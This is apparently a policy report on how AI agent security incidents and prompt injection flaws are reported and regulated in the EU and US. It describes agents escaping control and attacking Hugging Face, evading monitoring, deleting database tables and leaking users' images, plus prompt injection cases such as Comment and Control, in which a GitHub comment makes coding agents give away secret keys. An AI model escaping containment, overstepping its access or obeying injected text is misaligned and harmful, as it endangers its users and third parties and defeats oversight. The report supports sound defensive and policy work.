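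OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office but filed no formal report on a second case, in which independent researchers said its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) suggests that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

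### The AI Office's investigation

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily gave it documents after their summer incidents, but it judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 14 October, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said, without naming the companies, that such requests cover security, external evaluation and how labs monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether labs run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

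*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called the European Commission's inquiry an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal probes that month.

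Any such probe will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research and testing on models not yet on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this puts testing outside the Act. The exemption may not cover both of the models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face's servers began, but it never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office might have authority over GPT-5.6 Sol but not over the research model.

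### Federal action in the United States

Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that no federal law clearly required labs to report when their agents broke out, despite reports in October that incident reporting would become mandatory. Federal criminal law doesn't fit these cases well either, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta see no clearly responsible party when an agent acts by itself.

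The government gets information about models before they come out. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. Officials may learn a good deal from early access to a model, but that access doesn't oblige the lab to report an incident or publish a test result.

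On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to what Fischer and Presta describe as four layers of controls and audits. The accord is voluntary, so a regulator can't fine a company simply for breaking it.

Congress could go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members had put forward by early December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

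| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would matter most to a company in Hugging Face's position, because it could give victims a claim that current law may not. A shared federal evaluation could produce figures buyers can compare, but only if it tested prompt injection and the government published the results.

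### False and unsupported safety claims

The three state laws ban materially false or misleading statements only when they concern catastrophic risk or a developer's compliance with its own framework. They also exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that misreported how often attacks succeed against its browser agent would probably not break these laws.

General consumer law is a better fit. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and on 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), gives the fullest account. The inquiry began over the summer and, officials say, before the Hugging Face disclosure. The New York Post reported that the FTC was drafting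 demands for documents and testimony. As of 7 October, Brinsa had seen no report that the FTC had sent those demands, and the agency had not said which products or claims it was examining.

A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. For example, Anthropic had a basis in July for its claim that an attacker was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5. Repeating that claim in an advertisement after September's tests would be riskier.

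Omissions could matter more to buyers. Anthropic's 0.5% rate for browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 depends on safeguards that are absent from the API. A salesperson who quoted only that rate to a company connecting through the API might mislead it. Anthropic's system card also gives the rate without safeguards, so the card itself is much harder to challenge as deceptive.

Unfairness is harder to prove. The FTC has to show that a practice causes substantial injury, that customers had no reasonable way to escape it, and that any benefits to them or to competition don't make up for the harm. The injury can be a significant risk of concrete harm, but it cannot be speculative. The strongest known evidence may be OpenAI's admission in September that its agents had sent outside websites 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. Those users had not opted out of having their data used for training,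 but they could hardly have expected an agent to post their pictures online.

The FTC also plans to ask METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, for information. Brinsa argues that once a regulator asks for an evaluator's files, an evaluation becomes a record rather than reassurance. Such requests should help the FTC check labs' claims, though they may also make labs more careful about what they show outside evaluators.

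### Attack rates in comparable form

None of these regimes requires a lab to publish its agents' attack success rates in a form that buyers can compare. A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". The law requires a summary of catastrophic risk assessments, which a lab could provide without mentioning prompt injection. It encourages but doesn't require labs to follow industry best practice in their disclosures.

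Illinois requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, to help people verify claims about models. This would reduce manual data entry for buyers, but it would not make different labs' tests comparable.

New York has broader authority because its new office can require labs to publish more information if this serves safety and transparency. In principle, it could ask for the number of attempts, the attacker's resources and the safeguards in use. A lab might object that the act is about catastrophic risk, and that a hijacked email agent rarely causes a catastrophe. The office would have a better case for requiring attack success rates for agents that can reach critical systems.

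The EU comes closest to requiring comparable security tests. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but these evaluations are meant to find systemic risks, and the documentation goes to the AI Office. A separate article entitles companies that build products on a model to information about its capabilities and limitations, but it does not set a common attack test. No US federal measure now in force sets one either.

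Regulators will therefore see much more than buyers. A California official can read incident reports and summaries of the risk from models that a lab uses only internally, and the AI Office can demand documents that customers and rivals will not see. Buyers get the public frameworks, the transparency reports and, from 2028, redacted Illinois audits. The states will also publish annual reports on incidents or send them to lawmakers, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so a security chief can learn that incidents happened but not whose product was involved. The first report is due in California on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

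### Objections to the laws

Critics most often object that the definitions are too narrow. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a law covers only mass casualties and enormous losses, the government will mostly receive reports of events it already knows about. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, similarly argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

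A wider definition could produce more reports than regulators can handle. In September, Axios reported that labs and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed their guardrails, escaped test environments or tried to evade monitoring. Brinsa notes that most are not known to have caused harm, many were failed attempts and some came from tests designed to provoke the behaviour. Arnold and Llerena suggest that labs could send brief notices or periodic summaries of most events, and full reports only of the worst. That seems workable, but somebody has to decide which events are the worst, and in 2026 the labs decided this themselves.

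Industry groups object more to the burden, and Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* identifies the annual audits as contentious. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill and, as WAND reported, said it builds on safety practices that leading labs already follow voluntarily. Anthropic can afford auditors more easily than a start-up can, but the audit rule exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less. The complaint about overlap between states is more reasonable, because a lab could have to report one incident to three states and the AI Office, on different deadlines. All three states would accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead, though for Illinois that rule would also have to require audits, and no such rule exists yet.

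A reporting duty can also discourage labs from looking for problems. If a lab must send the state a summary of every risk assessment but can decide how thorough each one is, it has a reason to do fewer or weaker assessments. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for the assessments themselves. Illinois's auditors will be able to check whether a lab did the assessments it promised in its framework, but the lab still writes the framework.

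For buyers, the most serious problem with these reporting rules is secrecy. In California, members of the public can't use a records request to get an incident report. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state will share reports with lawmakers and the governor, possibly without material that companies call trade secrets. The legislature justified this secrecy by saying that details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Confidentiality may also make labs more candid. The European Commission has tried to encourage candour by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

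These are good reasons to withhold the details of a flaw until it is fixed, but they are much weaker afterward. They also don't justify permanently withholding the lab's name from buyers. Arnold and Llerena want governments to warn vulnerable companies and to discuss many of the risks in public, because outside experts contributed a great deal to the analysis of the Hugging Face breach.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page has a confidential portal where anyone can report an incident, so a company that finds an AI agent in its systems doesn't have to wait for the lab to report it. The state must review every incident report that a frontier developer files, but it may choose whether to review reports from others.

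## Reporting individual vulnerabilities in AI agents

State incident-reporting laws barely cover prompt injection, so customers mostly learn of flaws in AI agents through a voluntary system that researchers and software companies built for ordinary programs. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, went through this system and got a public catalogue number, but a group of flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, disclosed publicly in April 2026, did not get any.

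### How companies handle ordinary flaws

A researcher might find that a photo editor runs an attacker's code when someone opens a certain kind of file. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maker privately and keeps quiet for an agreed time while the maker prepares a fix. Many makers publish a policy listing the flaws they want to hear about, and some pay a bug bounty for a valid report.

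The flaw also gets a CVE identifier, a number in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711. The number lets the researcher, the maker and the customers confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the maker usually gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether the flaw qualifies. The catalogue record must name an affected product and should list the versions that contain the fix.

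Flaws also usually get a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score is higher if an attacker can exploit the flaw over the internet, without an account and without the victim doing anything. It also rises with the damage the flaw could do to the system's data and availability. A score of 9.0 or more counts as critical.

Finally, the maker releases the fix, and customers check which version they have. If version 4.1 of the photo editor has the flaw and version 4.2 doesn't, a scanning program can find every copy of 4.1 on a firm's computers.

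Prompt injection sometimes fits this process well. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024) includes it in a standard list of the types of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. CIRCL also shows a CVE record for a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. The record gives the exact ranges of affected versions, so a customer running GitLab 17.6.4 can see that 17.6.5 has the fix.

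### Where agents don't fit

People who find a vulnerability in an AI agent may have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. Among the policies that addressed AI, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks.

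A maker that receives a report will try to reproduce the attack, which may work only some of the time. That inconsistency also makes a fix hard to confirm. To rule out a useless fix with 95% confidence, the maker needs about 30 failures in a row for an attack that used to work 10% of the time, and about 300 for one that worked 1% of the time. Even then, the maker has tested only one wording of the attack.

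The cause can also be hard to identify. In the inbox example, the model followed a stranger's instructions, the mail tool let it send messages outside the firm, and the customer hadn't required approval for sending. The lab, the agent's builder and the customer could each have prevented the theft, and each could reasonably ask one of the others to fix it.

Sometimes every product works as documented and the danger comes entirely from the customer's settings. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe three developers who had turned off approvals for their coding agents on machines that could reach a live company database. Two of the agents deleted tables from it. The developers meant to rebuild these temporary tables, so the firm lost nothing, but the agents could have deleted important tables just as easily. The CVE rules advise against assigning a CVE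 number to well-documented settings that an authorised user has changed.

Salomon and colleagues propose that the firm create its own record of such a problem, listing the agents and accounts involved, what the agents could do, who must fix the problem and the proof that the fix worked. Salomon and colleagues work for a security company, and the records behind their example are confidential. Their proposal could help a security chief manage agents already in use, but the record would stay inside the firm, so other customers with the same settings would not learn from it.

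One attack may also work on several companies' products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that researchers often had to fill in a different form for each recipient. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. The survey found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors.

Even when everyone agrees on the cause of a vulnerability, the agent's maker may be unable to remove it. Blocking the reported wording can leave the agent open to a differently worded attack. If the agent runs on the maker's servers, customers may also have no version number to check.

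### EchoLeak

EchoLeak raised few of these problems. Microsoft alone ran Copilot, the affected product, so there was no dispute about who should act. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, the company could fix the flaw for every customer at once, before the public learned of it.

Customers still had to take Microsoft's word that the fix worked, because they didn't have the old and new versions to compare. With the CVE number, they could ask about the specific flaw, and they had a permanent public record of a serious problem in a product they might be renewing.

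EchoLeak's CVE number covers one flaw in one product. Willison had seen the same dangerous combination in a dozen other products, but EchoLeak's record does not list them. The fix also did not eliminate prompt injection in Copilot. If someone finds another way to make Copilot leak data, Microsoft will have to decide whether it is a new vulnerability or an unfixed part of the old one, and the CVE rules allow either.

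### Comment and Control

With help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, the security engineer Aonan Guan found a prompt injection method that worked on three coding agents and named it "Comment and Control." The agents run automatically on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. An attacker writes a comment or title there, and an agent that reads it while working gives away secret keys. The companies behind all three agents confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

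| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot Agent |
| Company's assessment | Critical | Confirmed | Known architectural limitation |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Reported change | Blocked one of the agent's tools | Added warnings to the model's instructions | None |
| CVE number or public advisory | None | None | None |

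The last row comes from Claw Times, which cites The Register.

Neither reported change removed the cause. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's agent still had the same tools after the change. Anthropic had blocked one tool instead of limiting the agent to the few it needed to review code. Guan thought the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, but had not tried to fully bypass the fix. GitHub already had three extra layers of protection around its agent, and Guan got past all of them, according to a copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster.

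Not every project that used these agents was exposed. According to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, GitHub's automation service does not by default reveal secrets to changes proposed from an outsider's copy of a project. With Copilot, someone on the project also had to assign the attacker's request to the agent.

infosecge's *Comment and Control* reports that Anthropic warned customers about this weakness before Guan published, describing the review tool as "not hardened against prompt injection". It attributes the warning to a system card for Claude Code but says it is paraphrasing, so the exact wording is uncertain. It also doesn't date the warning, so Anthropic could have added it after receiving Guan's private report. Still, a customer who read the warning in time had good reason not to let the tool process text from strangers.

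A warning in one product's documentation is much easier to miss than a CVE record. A security chief relying on a scanner would have found nothing about any of the three agents, even though Anthropic had given its flaw a CVSS score of 9.4, according to infosecge. The bounties were also a poor guide to severity. They totaled $1,937, while infosecge estimates that these companies typically pay $5,000 to $50,000 for a single critical flaw in other products.

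The companies could defend the lack of CVE numbers. The current CVE rules, which took effect four months after the findings were published, let assigners decide that a well-known and consistently documented default is not a vulnerability. The rules also discourage assigning numbers to bypasses of a filter that everyone knows is imperfect.

But the same rules define a vulnerability partly by its harm to confidentiality, and leaking keys clearly does such harm. Under the rules, assigners should give a number in doubtful cases. The rules also advise assigning one whether or not a fix exists, especially when other people need to act or assess their risk. Here, customers had to decide whether to take secret keys away from their agents. These points make a good case for numbering such flaws, probably separately for each product, since the rules call for separate numbers when products don't share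 the faulty code.

### Changing the CVE Program

The simplest reform would keep the existing CVE catalogue and explain how to use it for AI. A CVE record for an agent would still name the product, the type of flaw and the affected versions, and anyone could read it. In October 2025, a working group showed the CVE Board (2025) a draft guide on when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should get CVE numbers. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models. This suits the catalogue because an application has a maker and often a version.

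The program has adopted part of this approach. Its current rules forbid assigners to refuse a number solely because a product uses AI. When products inherit a flaw from another product they rely on, each application that uses the underlying product insecurely gets its own number if there is a secure way to use it; otherwise, one number covers them all. To apply this rule to agents built on a shared model, an assigner would have to judge whether anyone can use that model securely, and experts disagree about that.

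The best argument against assigning CVE numbers to more AI flaws is that the CVE Program is already overloaded. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) quotes a forecast of 70,135 new records in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, participants described backlogs of reports written with AI, many of them duplicated or wrong. They reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the program.

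Giving every successful wording of a prompt injection its own number would make this far worse. The rules can prevent that, because they give separate numbers only to flaws that makers can fix independently. If one change in permissions would stop a hundred wordings, they should share one number. This works less well if the only remedy is to train the model further, since nobody can predict which wordings the training will stop.

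The CVE Program's six-month *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models discover in software whose makers don't assign their own. It doesn't require the companies to number flaws in their own agents. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who called for AI companies to play a bigger role in the program, has since joined Anthropic as head of vulnerability disclosure, according to SecurityWeek.

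### A separate system for AI security

In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) argue that adapting the existing system is "doomed to fail". They write that everyone already knows nearly all models have weaknesses, so another report that a model can be fooled adds little. They would instead collect evidence of which weaknesses attackers exploit and how.

Under the proposal, a report would identify the exact model and version, describe the attacker's steps and explain how people use the system. A maker that couldn't share its model would demonstrate the same underlying flaw on a public one. An independent organisation would oversee reporting and advise the companies affected. Makers would receive harmful inputs in batches to use in the next round of training.

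The paper is a position statement, and it names no company that has adopted the whole scheme. Some parts, especially the exact model version, would help even within the CVE Program. But EchoLeak and the GitLab flaw show that the existing system can handle some prompt injections, so "doomed to fail" is an overstatement. Showing a flaw on a public model also requires knowing its cause, which Bieringer and colleagues admit may be impossible to find. Batches also have a drawback, because a customer with an exposed agent needs a warning before the next round of training.

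### One report for several makers

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that researchers don't have to fill in a dozen forms. It accepts reports of every kind of AI flaw, including those that have already caused harm. Only six fields are required, and further questions depend on earlier answers. A full report can record the model, its version and how the user accessed it. Developers need these details because Claude, for example, may behave differently on Anthropic's website than in another company's coding tool. Most existing forms have a dedicated field for the model's name but not for the other details.

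The program turns the answers into a file that other software can read. The researcher can keep it private or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and flaw databases. One report on Comment and Control could have gone at once to Anthropic, Google, GitHub and a coordinator such as CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps makers handle shared flaws.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT and MITRE, the non-profit that helps run the CVE Program, were among the organisations that helped design FLARE-AI. Several participants have committed to connecting their systems to it. Taking part doesn't oblige a company to fix anything or to publish the reports it receives. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI speeds up fixes.

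Sending a report to more people also makes it more likely to leak before the flaw is fixed. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by storing no reports centrally and letting the researcher choose the recipients. But a researcher may not know which companies are affected, and if a report goes to ten of them, any one could leak it.

### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers may hesitate to report vulnerabilities if testing a product could get them sued or banned from using it. A safe harbour for researchers is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow published rules. Safe harbours proposed for labs would protect companies that report their own risks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends combining safe harbour for researchers with standard report forms and centres that pass each report to the makers it concerns. A company could subscribe to reports about its own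 models, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity.

A researcher seeking legal protection would have to show what they tested and that they stayed within the rules. Piao and colleagues note that some vulnerability disclosure policies already offer partial safe harbour, but more than a third of the AI vendors they studied had no reporting channel. Longpre and colleagues consider legal protection essential and acknowledge that a reporting form can't provide it.

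An attacker who gets caught can also claim good faith. Clear rules help, such as testing only one's own accounts and stopping as soon as private data appears. Agents raise a harder problem because they act on other people's systems. A lab can promise not to sue over a test of its coding agent, but that promise doesn't bind the operator of the site where the agent works or the owner of the code it changes. Strong protection would need either a law or matching promises from several companies.

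### Severity scores for agents

CVSS has no field for the chance that an attack succeeds. It rates difficulty in broad terms, so an attack that works once in 500 tries could get the same score as one that works half the time. That difference matters more when a failed attempt might raise an alarm than when the attacker can retry freely.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System to supplement CVSS. The system rates features of the agent, such as how independently it acts, which tools it can use and what it remembers. A report would contain these ratings alongside the CVSS score, and makers and customers would use the result to decide what to fix first. Anthropic's reported 9.4 for its Comment and Control flaw was an ordinary CVSS score.

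A single score works poorly for an agent because customers give the same agent very different powers. A prompt injection flaw in a coding agent is minor if the agent can only read public code, but disastrous if it has credentials for a company's servers. Salomon and colleagues deliberately gave their definition no numerical score. A maker could publish scores for a few typical set-ups, and customers could use the score for the one closest to theirs.

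More detailed scoring also leaves more room for error. Speakers at the CVE Program's July forum warned that reports written with AI often exaggerate severity. Models did better when they assessed each criterion separately than when they produced only a number.

### Transluce's two categories

Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sorts its findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. Under its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a security vulnerability must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable. Attackers must also be able to use it to cause harm soon, and a specific, feasible fix must exist. Most other problems with a model's conduct, such as flattery or deception, are behavioural flaws.

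Transluce generally reports a security vulnerability to the system's maker first and goes public within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait while the maker works on a fix. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak, so it would have needed an extension under this policy. If the flaw might affect other companies' systems, Transluce may warn those companies too. It tries to give the maker reproducible examples, but may hold some back to test the fix later.

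Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the maker before publishing a behavioural flaw. Keeping a flaw secret doesn't protect anyone if the maker can't fix it soon, and publishing it may help customers choose a safer product. Makers that punish researchers or lack a reasonable policy with a safe harbour may also get no warning, which gives them a reason to adopt such a policy.

The policy binds only Transluce. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators, requires them to have a disclosure policy, but that policy does not have to use the same two categories.

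Prompt injection is hard to place in this scheme because the categories depend partly on whether a fix exists. EchoLeak was clearly a security vulnerability. For Comment and Control, giving the agents fewer tools would count as a feasible fix, but GitHub called its flaw an architectural limitation. If Transluce accepted that description, GitHub could lose the advance notice that a fixable flaw would normally get. This is harsh on makers but defensible, since customers can protect themselves from a permanent weakness only if they know about it. But Transluce may judge a flaw unfixable when the maker, which knows the product better, could have fixed it within weeks.

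### Reporting a broken promise

All these schemes need some agreement about what counts as a flaw. An organiser of two public attack events at DEF CON, a hacker conference, tried using the model card to define one. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* explains that participants in the second event won bounties for showing that a model's behaviour contradicted a statement in its card. Each report covered one statement and included a set of test cases, so that reviewers could see a pattern rather than one odd answer.

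Participants liked the format, but the organiser concluded that it would not scale if each company handled such reports by hand. A report might reveal a fault in the model, a gap in the tests or a badly written promise in the card, and each needs a different fix. The organiser proposed a shared list of uses and restrictions, each with its own tests, from which makers could choose what to promise.

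A system card that worked this way would give outsiders a definite claim to challenge. OpenAI's resistance figure for GPT-6 Astra does not, because if a researcher used different attacks from OpenAI's and broke the model in 5% of attempts, they would have found a weakness but would not have disproved the figure.

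## Proposals for standard reporting of agent security tests

Outsiders can disprove a security claim only if the lab has stated exactly what it tested. A standard form could require labs to state this for every attack rate they publish. The best precedent is STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

### The STREAM checklist

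*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist of 28 criteria in six groups, written after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist covers benchmarks, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions.

| Group | Examples of what a lab should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger in question, the scores that would rule it in or out, a sample question |
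| Construction and grading | Number of questions, scoring method, how well an automatic grader agrees with people |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, how testers drew out the model's best performance |
| Performance | Average or maximum score, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Human scores or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | Conclusions, what would disprove them, disagreements, time to study the results before release |

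The criteria measure how well a lab describes a test, so a lab can get full marks for describing a bad test well. If a detail could help someone build a weapon, the lab can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead of the detail.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to score three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting separately, and all three then settled any differences. They also invited each company's safety team to object.

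Merging alternatives, such as the separate criteria for human and automatic grading, leaves 23 criteria. Eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any report. Individual tests met far fewer criteria than the reports met together. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

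Google, OpenAI and Anthropic often left different information out of their reports. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Google published margins of error but no human scores, and the other two did the reverse. Each lab could have improved its report by including what another had published. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other papers to Google's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Readers couldn't see this in Google's report because it compared the model only with older Gemini models.

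Another case shows how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI gave o3 a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which makes the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires picking every correct answer. This time o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, but readers had no way of knowing that it might be hiding progress. (SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out.)

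All three scorers had helped write the STREAM checklist. They chose some of the most detailed reports available, so typical reports were probably worse. The reports predate the checklist, so the study can't show whether labs would follow it.

McCaslin and colleagues think the STREAM checklist would be relatively easy to extend to cybersecurity. It would need extra fields for attack tests, though. A biology question doesn't change in response to the model's answers, so the checklist has no fields for how the attacker was trained or how many tries the attacker had at each target.

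### Proposals for other readers

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template to help readers decide how far to trust an evaluation, with a focus on who ran it and under what terms. The template covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the lab chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. A lab could include the completed template as a section of its system card.

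Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each report 0, 1 or 2 on each part of the template. The average was 1.25 for the scope of the evaluation and 1.15 for its methods, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. A report could get full marks for stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why, so the low scores reflect missing information, not necessarily bad practice.

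These fields matter for interpreting attack rates. Gray Swan sells software that blocks the kinds of attack its tests find, and a completed audit card would disclose this next to the results. The template also covers when a result will go out of date, such as after further training or a change to a system component.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), by five employees of the software company Red Hat, proposes a Hazard-Aware System Card for companies that run AI systems. The card describes the whole system, including its models, data sources and safeguards. It lists known hazards, the protections against each, and the flaws fixed in each version. Software would generate the card in a machine-readable format when the maker builds the product. A customer's software could then block an update if the card listed a hazard without describing what the maker had done about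 it.

Safety hazards would get their own numbers. In a hypothetical example, users get dangerous medical advice from a chatbot by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The maker labels the problem ASH-2025-0142, strengthens a safeguard and publishes a new version of the card. Makers would assign these numbers themselves until a central body existed, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit could lead to duplicates and confusion.

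The card could also miss some prompt injections. It lists security flaws by CVE number and reserves the new hazard numbers for safety problems. The Comment and Control attacks on three coding agents were security flaws without CVE numbers, so they might have appeared in neither list. Sidhpurwala and colleagues have published working code for generating the cards, but they demonstrate them on an imaginary product.

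The Partnership on AI's draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) is mainly for investors. It covers a whole company under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. It suggests reporting on AI system safety, incidents and audit results, but doesn't specify any tests. Companies would report only material information, meaning information that could influence the reader's decisions. This limit is sensible because an investor has little use for the number of attacks per scenario. The draft creates no new requirements, and in late September it was still open for feedback, according to Allison-Hope and Wallace.

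For a security chief, the most useful page in Partnership on AI's draft is a table that matches documents to readers. The table lists business customers, regulators, insurers and safety researchers as primary readers of both system cards and incident reports, so details of attack tests belong in the system card.

Some buyers would prefer a single grade. In February, MLCommons (2026) planned to turn its benchmark results into a "risk label" for purchasing decisions, but the benchmark covers general model safety rather than agent security. A single label for agents would hide differences between surfaces, such as Claude Fable 5.1's higher attack rate in computer use than in coding.

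### Work by standards bodies

In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for information about agent security in the Federal Register. Its notice cites research by CAISI staff on agent hijacking and describes protections already in use, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs. NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST's recent work focuses increasingly on security controls, managing agents' identities and making systems work together. These topics have more to do with building secure agents than with reporting how often attacks succeed.

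NIST's work on testing is closer to what buyers need. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March on a draft of voluntary practices for language models. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which offered NIST more research on the reliability of agents. NIST's *New Report*, which deals with statistics, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can mix up different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty. For example, attempt-level and scenario-level attack rates are easy to mix up.

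NIST has also outlined a broader standard for testing AI, but does not expect it to prescribe particular methods, because methods change too fast. A standard that general could last for years, but two labs could both follow it and still publish attack rates that can't be compared.

Government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU have published joint guidance for outside evaluators, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It excludes red-teaming and leaves most questions about agents to other documents, but its rule that evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model would suit attack tests well. The guidance lets them vary the prompts to see the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another.

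In a standard attack test, every attacker would have the same goals, number of attempts and definition of success, but could vary the wording of the attacks. Replaying identical text against every model would favour the models it wasn't written to fool, as happened with Gray Swan's benchmark.

### A form for attack tests

The fields in the table below are this report's own synthesis of STREAM, Audit Cards and the research on measuring attacks. None of these organisations has proposed them as a set. The entries describe Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, the agent security test that appears in both system cards.

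| Field | Claude Opus 5 card, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and product version | Opus 5 without added safeguards | A version of Astra with safeguards |
| Surface | Average over the benchmark's surfaces | Same |
| Attacker and training | Human contestants, early 2026 | Human contestants, including some from April |
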